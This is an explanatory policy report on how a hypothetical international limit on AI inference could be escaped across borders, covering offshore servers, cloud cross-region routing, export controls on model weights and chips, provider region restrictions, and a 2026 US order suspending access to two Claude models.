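# AI inference across borders under an international limit: foreign-served models, offshore servers and state responsibility

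## What an inference limit would restrict and how inference crosses borders

An inference limit is a rule in an international agreement that caps, licenses or prohibits some of the running of trained AI models. It binds only the agreement's parties, the states that have joined it. A person in one of those states can still send a question to a model in a country that never joined and get an answer within seconds. No inference limit is in force. Researchers have sketched a few, but governments have so far focused their rules on AI computing on training.

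### Training, inference and the parts of a served model

To train a model, a developer feeds it very large quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. The weights are stored in a file, which is loaded onto suitable chips to run the model and can be moved like any other file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

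Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and each additional token requires more computation. Engineers count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

A provider is a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. Its serving fleet is the chips and servers it uses to do so. Customers' software usually reaches the model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving outputs without holding the weights. A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres, and customers who rent AI chips there choose what to run on them. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can then serve these open-weight models, even without the developer's approval.

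### Forms an inference limit could take

Hardware is the easiest thing to count. A cap on installed chips would give each party a ceiling on computing power. US export controls already use a common unit for this, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The most detailed draft agreement, published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), measures computing power against Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 15,840 TPP, and officials can add up TPP over any number of chips. But a chip cap is blunt because it restricts training and inference together. A party at its ceiling would have to decide which of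 the two to give up.

A cap on the amount of inference would be more direct. It could limit the total tokens or FLOP per year, or the maximum speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists two that cap processing speed as well as training. Miotti and colleagues propose a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre proposes 10²⁰, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Totals are harder to police than speeds because someone has to meter every chip continuously, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance.

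Licensing would put the duty on companies. A state would let large providers serve models only if they met conditions such as reporting inference volumes or checking customers. Two of the eight proposals, again those of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre, would license developers or users. Licensing works better when a country has fewer providers. Open-weight models make it less effective because they let a small firm or a single laboratory run models without a provider.

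States could also ban certain uses of inference without limiting the total amount. Automated AI research is the main candidate, because a model that can do this research could speed up AI progress through inference alone. Barnett describes two ways of policing such a ban. Monitors could look for prohibited workloads, which requires someone to learn what people are asking for. They could instead check that chips run only models on an approved list. This requires knowing only which model is running, but it excludes every model that nobody has vetted.

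None of this is law between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these are not arms control and include no enforcement or verification. Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from their talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

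### Existing thresholds count training

Laws that use an amount of computation as a trigger use the amount that went into training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three instruments. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 in the United States, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. The United Kingdom's code for frontier AI, which has no statutory force, uses comparable benchmarks. None of the three attaches a duty to inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 also has a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, combined with a test of company revenue.

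Ord also mentions a partial exception. The code of practice that spells out the EU Act's duties for the most advanced models requires developers to account for inference compute. This affects how they assess a model's risks but does not limit how much inference anyone may run.

The case for covering inference rests mostly on inference scaling, the practice of letting a model compute for longer on each question. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that scores on a hard mathematics test rise as the model uses more computation per answer. Ord reports an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training (the first stage of training), until the gains level off. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. A regulator with a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP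 would not have reviewed that model. Ansari adds that capability now also arises after training when developers embed models in software that lets them use tools and work in long loops, and when they compress models to run on consumer hardware.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public benchmark results to estimate how much extra inference can make up for less training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models with ten times the training achieved with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reducing training by a factor of ten requires 1.4 orders of magnitude (about 25 times) more inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is nearer to 1.2 orders. For the thousandfold reduction in training in Ord's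 example, the lower rate implies about 3,000 times more inference and the higher rate about 16,000 times, so Ord's figure of 10,000 falls between them.

There is therefore little dispute about the exchange rate. The main question is whether a small model can keep improving that far as it uses more tokens, and the data support the thresholds. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, performance flattened past a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. On most of the benchmarks, however, scores have come to peak at higher token counts over time. The evidence is also limited, because the training figures for most closed models are outside estimates and the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics.

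A second worry, that inference feeds back into training, holds up better under this analysis. A developer can let a model think for a long time, collect the good answers, and train a successor on them. Public data cannot show whether companies have closed that loop, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, with the cost of running models through one standard set of tests falling about 73-fold a year.

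Barnett argues that states should limit training and leave inference on existing models alone. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so an authority could not expect to find every site able to run one, even if it could find every site able to train one. Inference also brings most of the economic benefit that would make a halt to training bearable. If dangerous results did require a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those under a training limit.

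This argument about cost is strong, but Barnett says openly that it holds only while no developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could cause mass harm directly or help build a system that could. Once such a model exists, states have to control inference as well. They cannot rely on deleting the model instead, because no state can prove to another that it has destroyed every copy. Scher and colleagues say the same in their commentary. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether inference could ever need a limit than about whether such a model exists yet or soon will. Barnett is also one of the draft's authors and mentored Ruiloba Portilla's project, so the defence of training thresholds given here comes largely from one institute.

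### The MIRI draft agreement

That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its governance team wants states to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's November 2025 draft has fifteen articles and envisions a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft relies on a register of AI chips. Each party must move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into a declared facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a job together. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the party must give a central technical body a list of these clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and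 it must update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to transfer chips, even within one country, needs that body's approval, and the party must announce the transfer 14 days ahead.

The limits themselves concern training:

| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a finished model or of any model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
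| Above 10²² FLOP and below the prohibitions | Needs approval; inspectors monitor it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The 16-H100 threshold is consistent with these numbers. The drafters calculate that a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so nobody could get far beyond the prohibition threshold on undeclared hardware.

The draft sets no limit on the amount of inference on registered chips. Parties may go on running existing services, such as ChatGPT, as long as inspectors can establish that the chips are not being used for forbidden training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which suffice for inference with current techniques but make large-scale training impractical. The draft does restrict inference indirectly. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a facility, its operator must switch the chips off, which stops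 all inference there. The coalition's executive council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. Finally, the draft bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban would presumably cover having a model do such research, although the drafters admit that they do not know how hard it would be to monitor inference for this.

The draft leaves inference unrestricted because its drafters judged, as of August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to advance superintelligence by much. If states came to judge otherwise, the draft already provides a good part of what an inference limit would need, namely a register, inspectors and a unit of account. But its declaration threshold would be too high. Training a model on 16 chips would mean a two-year wait, which is an obstacle, but someone who already has the weights can start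 serving the model the same day. On Barnett's figures, a cluster below the threshold may be large enough to serve a frontier model.

The other gap is geographical. Each party answers for the chips and the entities within its own jurisdiction.

### The four places a request can touch

Suppose a translator in Lisbon asks the assistant in her office software a question. The software's maker, in Dublin, adds instructions and forwards the request under its own account to an AI company headquartered in San Francisco. That company's system routes the request to a data centre with free capacity in Johor, Malaysia. Chips there, with a copy of the model's weights in memory, compute the answer token by token, and the answer returns by the same route.

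The request involves a user, an intermediary, the provider's seat (the country where the provider has its headquarters) and the chips. Each gives one government a way to control the inference. Portugal can forbid the translator to use the service. Ireland can demand the software maker's records, which may be the only ones that connect the request to her. An intermediary that passes on requests under its own accounts, so that the provider does not see the users, is called a relay. The United States can give orders to the AI company, and Malaysia can send inspectors into the building. Ansari separates roles in a similar way for regulation within a country, arguing that the company that serves a model is often not the one that trained it, and that neither writes the requests.

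Scher and colleagues address a version of this problem in their rules on research. Their example is a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and they worded the ban so that each of the three states must stop the part under its jurisdiction. The draft has no similar rule for ordinary inference.

Inference is also much easier to relocate than training. Training benefits from having its chips in one data centre, whereas a provider can spread inference over many sites. Ord expects this to make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls less effective. Inference can leave a party's control by three routes. The table covers inference started by people or companies in a party state and shows which of the four places each route puts outside the agreement.

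| Route | User | Intermediary | Provider's seat | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users call a model served abroad | Inside | Either | Outside | Outside |
| A provider moves its servers abroad | Either | Either | Inside | Outside |
| A customer rents chips in another country | Inside | Either (the cloud provider) | Inside (the customer runs the model itself) | Outside |

The last column is the same in every row, so a cap on installed chips, or a register like MIRI's, would miss all three routes if it covered only chips on the parties' own soil. Licences would work better against a provider that has moved its servers, because the company is still at home and has something to lose there. They would reach the customer who rents chips abroad only if the agreement treated that customer as a provider. They do nothing directly against a foreign provider, so the party has to act on its own users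 or on an intermediary within its borders. A ban on certain uses can bind those users wherever the chips are, if the state can find out what they asked a foreign server to do.

Companies from non-parties also rent chips inside parties. The chips are then on the register, but the outputs go to someone outside the agreement. MIRI's commentary mentions that parties could cut non-parties off from such rentals and from API access. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Commerce Department has already restricted Chinese organisations' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

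The routes differ in what has to cross the border. A provider that moves its servers must find buildings, power and chips abroad, and under the MIRI draft it could not ship registered chips out of a state party without approval. A customer who rents servers abroad needs a contract and a copy of the weights. When a user calls a foreign model, only a few kilobytes of text cross the border in each direction.

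## Moving a model's servers abroad

A provider that wants to serve its users from another country has to accept longer network paths, copy the weights, find chips and power, and stay within the law. The distance adds a fraction of a second to each answer and the weights take minutes to copy, but assembling a new fleet of chips takes months, unless the provider already has chips abroad.

### Network delay and data volume

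Text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a prompt of 20,000 tokens (some 15,000 English words) is 80 kilobytes, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is 4 kilobytes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to produce that answer. The round trip to a server on another continent might add 200 milliseconds, or 1% of that time.

Measured figures are close to this. In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) simulated a service with sites in Europe, the eastern United States, Asia and South America. They used a year of delay measurements between Amazon's data centres, and the median round trip between those regions took 85 to 280 milliseconds. They also timed a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on real chips. It took 15.5 to 54 milliseconds per output token, depending on how busy the chips were, so a 1,000-token answer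 would take 15.5 to 54 seconds. The round trip would add between 0.2% and 1.8% to that time.

The added delay is a larger share of the response time for short answers. In *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测*, the blogger chaosreload timed 1,260 requests in April 2026, each for a three-sentence explanation of cloud computing. Some requests stayed in the caller's part of the world, while Amazon could send the others anywhere. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, worldwide routing lengthened the median reply from 2.5 to 2.8 seconds for callers in Frankfurt and from 2.2 to 2.7 seconds in Tokyo. The same half second would add 2.5% to a 20-second answer. For a faster Amazon model, the increase in Tokyo was 43%. Response times barely changed for callers in the United States, probably because Amazon sent most of the requests there anyway. This is one person's test, with few calls for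 each combination of model, location and routing, but the size of the effect fits the round-trip times.

Using a more distant data centre can even shorten the wait. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) collected over 900,000 measurements of how long callers waited for the first token from another small model, Claude 3 Haiku, when sending requests between Amazon regions in August 2025 and January 2026. The median wait was shortest when the caller used a nearby data centre. But among the slowest 5% of requests, callers in London, Virginia and Oregon waited least when they sent their requests to another continent. Martin and Dogar infer that the local chips had queues. They could not look inside Amazon's service to confirm this, but they checked the network connections separately and found them stable.

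Delay matters more when a person or a machine reacts to the model from moment to moment. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI traffic on mobile networks, attributes most of the wait in coding and reasoning chats to generating the text, but reports that a real-time voice assistant got slower on every measure as the network got worse. An extra third of a second before each reply is easy to hear in a conversation. A controller that corrects a robot's grip 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds for each correction, which is less than the shortest of the intercontinental round trips above. The controller therefore has to run nearby, although a slower planning model could run abroad.

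With live video, data volume also becomes a problem. A camera stream of 5 megabits a second carries as much data every eighth of a second as the whole 20,000-token prompt. Text volume is no obstacle, even for an entire company. A provider that handled a trillion tokens a day would move about 4 terabytes of text, or an average of 370 megabits a second. Packaging the tokens for transmission multiplies this several times, but the total is still small next to what an international cable carries.

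A neighbouring country outside the agreement could host services that need fast responses, such as voice and perhaps some robotics, for users in member countries. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds only about 10 milliseconds to a round trip.

Providers could even route messages indirectly without adding much delay. *PlanetServe* (2025), a design for serving models through a chain of volunteer machines, includes a test in which messages passed through five regions on four continents. Setting up a session took 0.58 seconds on average, and each later exchange took 0.92 seconds. These delays are short compared with the time the model itself needs, although a user in a fast conversation might notice them.

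### Cross-border routing as a commercial product

Cloud companies already sell offshore inference as an ordinary feature. Amazon Bedrock lets customers use models from several developers on the servers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, a customer who chooses a global profile allows AWS to process each request in any supported commercial region. This costs about 10% less per token than routing within one geography. The price depends on the region the customer calls from, and the customer's logs stay in that region.

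Many AWS customers forbid their staff to use certain regions by name. These rules do not block requests that use global routing, because AWS's permission system treats the destination as "unspecified", so companies have to block global routing separately. The customer's audit log still has a field for the region where the model ran, as chaosreload points out. AWS fixes the regions in a geographic profile when it creates the profile, but it adds new commercial regions to global profiles as they open.

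Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud can keep processing in a single region, keep it within a "data zone" covering the United States or the European Union, or choose a global option under which any Azure region may process the prompts and answers. Stored data stays in the chosen geography under all three options. Global customers get the highest usage limits and receive new models first. For large jobs that can wait, Microsoft charges half price and aims to finish within 24 hours, so a delay of 200 milliseconds would not matter.

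As of May 2026, Microsoft's European data zone included data centres in Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, and Microsoft may add others without notice. If the EU's members joined an inference limit and Switzerland did not, a customer in Milan could select the European zone and still have some of its inference run in Switzerland, outside the agreement.

Google Cloud may likewise run requests to its global endpoint in any of its locations, sending each one to a region with available capacity. It recommends this option to customers who want maximum capacity and the lowest cost. Smaller companies do the same. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making AI agents more reliable, lists Cloudflare's Workers AI among services with cross-region inference and notes that developers who use it do not learn which region runs their request. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026) describes forwarding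 requests to copies of a model around the world as increasingly common.

Companies built software that routes inference between sites so that they could use idle chips and avoid local shortages. The same software would let a provider with sites in both party and non-party states move inference out of the agreement's reach by changing the settings, and its customers might never know.

Cloud companies can also use the same software to keep inference within the countries that are parties to an agreement, as they now do within the United States. AWS's prices suggest that this would be affordable, since it charges only about a tenth more for routing within one geography. That figure reflects today's market, in which inference in those regions is not capped. If a limit made capacity inside the zone scarce, the price difference and the temptation to route inference outside the zone would both grow.

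A provider can also split the work on a single answer between two places. Many services use a small "draft" model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This is faster than having the large model write every token. Martin and Dogar moved much of the draft model's work from a busy data centre to a second one, which cut the drafting at the busy site by more than half. Their cloud test used two sites on the US east coast, and in simulation the benefit shrank as the distance between sites grew. Splitting the work this way between neighbouring countries could still leave part of an answer's computation on each side of a border.

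### Weights, chips and power

A provider can copy a large model to servers abroad in minutes or hours, depending on the speed of the link. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, occupies 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, if each parameter takes one byte. Copying it takes 14 minutes over a link running at a full 10 gigabits a second, and two hours and twenty minutes over a link a tenth as fast. The provider has to copy each version of the model to each site only once.

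Moving the chips takes far longer. The model's 1.05 terabytes of weights must fit in the chips' memory while it runs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 14 can hold the weights, and 16 leave about 230 gigabytes for the requests in progress. One working copy would therefore just fit on a 16-chip cluster, which would not have to be declared under MIRI's draft.

However, one copy of a model serves few people, so the number of chips needed rises with the number of users. In tests by Topcu and colleagues, three Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100), each running its own copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, could together summarise about 28 news articles a second. At that rate, a service with 4,000 such requests a second would need over 400 chips. The model tested is less than a hundredth the size of Mistral Large 4, and the summaries were about 71 tokens long. A provider with millions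 of users and a frontier model needs many thousands of newer chips, along with buildings, cooling and electricity. If it has none of these abroad, it can expect to spend months on orders, export licences and construction, and new power connections often take longer.

A provider that wanted to move its best model abroad could also find that most of its foreign sites were unsuitable, because the newest chips usually reach a few regions first. When Martin and Dogar studied Bedrock, it operated in 30 regions, but only three offered Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most capable models available. Many more regions offered smaller models.

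Spare capacity also limits how much traffic a provider can suddenly move abroad. In a simulation by Topcu and colleagues, routing software sent requests preferentially to data centres on cleaner electricity grids. At low load, this cut carbon emissions by up to 60% compared with spreading requests evenly. At high load, the best savings fell to between 32% and 38% because the clean sites filled up. A simpler method, which sent each request to the cleanest site that still looked fast enough, missed its response-time targets for up to 55% of requests. Similarly, a provider that preferred sites outside an agreement could divert some traffic there on the first day, but not all of it until it had installed more chips at those sites.

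Power is less of an obstacle for inference than for training. Ord expects inference to ease the problem of finding a lot of electricity in one place, because it can run at many sites. A provider could use ordinary data centres in countries that could never power a training cluster.

Ord's analysis also suggests that chips will matter more over time and weights less. If a model needs a hundred times more computation for each answer, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. Someone who gets the weights for free still has to pay for that computation. This would favour an agreement that tracks chips over one that tries to guard weights. The exception is a user who needs the model for only a few dangerous tasks, such as seeking information for a biological weapon, and could run them on a small cluster given enough time.

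### Four ways to serve a model from abroad

A provider can own the foreign servers, lease them, license its weights to a foreign company, or publish the weights for anyone to use. The choice affects how quickly the provider can start and how much power its home government keeps over the result. The times in the table are rough estimates for a finished model.

| Method | Time to start | Who runs the model | What the home state can still do |
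|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | Months to years | The provider | Order the provider to report its chips or stop |
| Leased capacity | Days to weeks, if chips are free | The provider, on another company's chips | Order the provider to stop |
| Licence to a foreign operator | As soon as the operator has chips | The operator | Forbid the licence, or make the provider withdraw it |
| Published weights | Hours | Anyone with enough chips | Forbid publication beforehand |

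A provider that runs its own data centre abroad keeps its secrets and its revenue, but its home state still has considerable leverage over it. The chips appear in the provider's accounts, and its managers and usually its main customers are still at home. The provider has also invested a great deal of money in a building that the host country can inspect, tax or close.

Leasing is faster and easier to reverse. The provider controls the model while a cloud company controls the hardware, and the two may answer to different governments. An inspector visiting the building would find the cloud company's chips but might not learn whose model was running on them. Leasing is the obvious choice for a provider that expects a limit to be temporary or wants to test how strictly a government enforces one.

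A developer can license its model to another company, which then runs the inference. AWS and Google, for example, both sell access to Anthropic's Claude. If the operator is in a country outside the agreement, the developer can truthfully tell its home government that it runs nothing abroad, though it may still collect a fee for every token. The home state can regulate the contract but cannot give orders to the operator. If the developer withdraws the licence, it has no sure way to confirm that the operator has deleted its copy of the model. An agreement that counted only the inference a company performs itself would encourage this arrangement.

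Publishing a model's weights means giving up all control over its use. Google Cloud, an American company, lists DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen models in its catalogue, all with weights released by their Chinese developers. China's government could not stop this by limiting what those developers run on their own servers. American and European governments would have the same problem with open-weight models developed in their countries. If an inference limit were adopted later, copies of all these models would already be in non-party countries, where only the supply of chips would restrict their use.

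A company that depends on charging for access will not publish its best weights to escape a cap, because it would lose the income it wanted to protect. Its realistic choices are to run its own servers abroad, lease servers there, or license the model to a foreign operator. In the first two cases its home state can still regulate it, unless it also moves its headquarters and becomes a foreign provider.

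### Export controls on model weights

The United States briefly had a rule on moving model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new export-control class, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The class covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Companies needed a licence to export these weights, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). A companion provision extended the control to some weights that developers produced abroad with American technology.

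BIS also saw that weights could be exported through cloud companies, so it added a warning sign to its guidance for American cloud providers that help a foreign company's US subsidiary train an advanced model and then hand over the finished weights. Such a provider might not think of itself as an exporter, because it had sold only computing time.

BIS never enforced the control. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler instructed enforcement officials accordingly. The class remained in the regulations until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. 4E091 therefore offers no evidence on whether a licence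 requirement can keep weights in a country.

The export control required a developer to get permission before sending secret weights to even one foreign data centre, but it did not cover weights that the developer had published for anyone to download. That exemption may make sense for an export control, since officials cannot license every download. But an inference limit that copied it would not cover open publication, the method of moving a model abroad over which the home state has least control.

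The rule that replaced 4E091 deals with chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. The rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The licence requirement does not apply to qualifying buyers and users with headquarters in the United States, although the exporter must report the transaction. An American provider may therefore find it easier than a European one to install its own servers in Malaysia.

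China is drafting an export control that does cover models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. TrustList's *China drafts export limits on 23 AI technologies, models included* relies on a question-and-answer statement by the commerce ministry. It takes the technical thresholds from a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and marks them as unconfirmed. By that account the draft would restrict a frontier model if it took 10²⁶ operations to train, has two trillion parameters or ranks among the top ten in the world. The listing is only a proposal, but companies must already register any technology on the draft list before they export it.

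The ministry's answers distinguish between several ways of serving a model abroad:

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Deploys it locally abroad in other ways | Export that needs a licence |
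| Publishes it | Can qualify for an automatic licence |

An automatic licence takes effect almost as soon as the exporter declares the transaction. Building and running computing centres abroad can also qualify for one. The draft would therefore mainly restrict licensing to a foreign operator, and would do little to restrict a Chinese provider that moved its own servers.

Both governments want to control who gets their technology without keeping their own companies from doing business overseas. BIS (2026) describes the global adoption of American technology as a national aim in the announcement of its new rule. Under an inference limit, a state would have to count or restrict what its own companies run abroad, even when no rival has access to the weights, and neither set of controls was designed for that. Some existing measures would still be useful, such as China's register of technology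 exports and the American reports on chip shipments. But China's automatic licences and the American exclusion are lenient toward exactly the companies that a state would need to monitor under an inference limit.

### Evidence that regulation moves data centres

All of this concerns what a provider could do. There is only limited evidence on whether regulation actually makes companies move.

The best example comes from Southeast Asia. After the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy these chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries where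 developers were building data centres to sell computing power to China.

The sequence is consistent with computing moving to wherever the rules allow it. But the account comes from lawyers explaining a new regulation, and they give no chip counts. They also think some of the imported chips probably went on to China illegally, so the import rankings mix relocated computing with smuggling. BIS's announcement supports the account in general terms, since the bureau says its rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule's stated purpose is weak evidence of how widespread the practice is, however.

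AI companies everywhere were also short of chips and electricity in those years, and a country with available land, cheap power and growing demand of its own would have attracted data centres even without export controls. Separating the effect of the controls from these other causes would require knowing who used the new data centres and what they would have built otherwise, which the import rankings don't show.

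An inference limit would probably give providers less reason to move abroad than the chip embargo gave Chinese companies. The embargo left those companies with no lawful way to run the best American chips at home, whereas a limit would let providers keep serving up to the cap, and only the excess would have to move. But the largest American providers might find it easier to move, because they already have data centres, while Chinese companies had to wait for someone else to build them. Providers could also send their existing chips abroad if an agreement did not restrict chip transfers.

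Commercial routing is better documented, and small incentives are enough to move some requests. Some customers accept processing in any country in return for a discount of about 10%, higher usage limits or earlier access to new models. *SkyWalker* (2025) explains that providers spread inference over several regions to be near their users and to avoid depending on the supply of chips in one place. An inference limit would add to these incentives if it made capacity at home scarce or expensive.

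Regulation can also keep inference within a jurisdiction. Microsoft and Google both offer zones for customers whose data must stay in the United States or the EU, and AWS advises organisations with such requirements to check whether global routing suits them. The zones work because the companies that maintain them have customers, staff and chips in those jurisdictions. A provider that had moved its staff and chips elsewhere would risk losing only its customers there.

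## Users inside a party calling models served abroad

To stop a person in a party state from calling a model served abroad, the provider can refuse the user, or the user's own state can block the service or forbid people to use it.

Most of the evidence concerns providers refusing users, because American AI companies have spent several years trying to keep out users in China. Under an inference limit, providers would often want to accept users from the restricted countries. A company in a non-party state would earn money from each customer, and its government would not have promised to stop it.

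### How providers refuse users

OpenAI supports its API only in the countries and territories on its published list. It may suspend anyone who uses the service elsewhere or offers it there, including resellers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company also blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country. It verifies a phone number when an account creates its first API key (the code that identifies a customer's software), and OpenAI's help pages indicate that it blocks internet-based numbers.

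None of these checks observes the user's location or identity directly:

| What the provider checks | What it learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The location of the last server that handled the connection | A user behind a relay or a VPN, which sends traffic through a server elsewhere |
| Payment method | The country that issued the card | A card that belongs to someone else |
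| Phone number | The country of the number | A number that belongs to someone else |
| Live face scan | That a real person opened the account | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Company ownership | Where the controlling owners have their headquarters | Owners who hide behind other people, and customers who sign up as individuals |

The checks also block legitimate customers. OpenAI warns that people who travel to an unsupported country may have trouble logging in, and that some still see the error after they return home.

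Companies need a separate test, because a firm from an excluded country can set up a subsidiary in a permitted one and use that subsidiary's address, cards and phones. Anthropic reported in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from China and other excluded regions were doing this. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The rule excludes a Singapore firm that a Hangzhou company owns outright, and any firm that the Singapore firm owns. A 40% stake would fall below the threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse the firm if the stake gave the Chinese owner control.

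Anthropic gave two main reasons. Countries like China can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and those companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation.

Other providers have looser rules. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export-control law did not forbid these sales. Google says it permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, but it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. A company that one provider excludes can therefore try a competitor.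 If an agreement relied on region restrictions, the parties would have to impose the same ownership test on all their providers.

### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disclosed the order that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic responded to the order by disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

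Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Companies and other organisations lost access for the same reason. In an essay on the episode, okhodjaev points out that a foreign bank is not a national of any country, so it lost the models only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to assess whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

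The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Fortune, 2026), after Anthropic had agreed to security conditions, according to DW.

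Anthropic and a member of the cabinet have both confirmed that the US government limited foreign access to American models. The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. It later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, and argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

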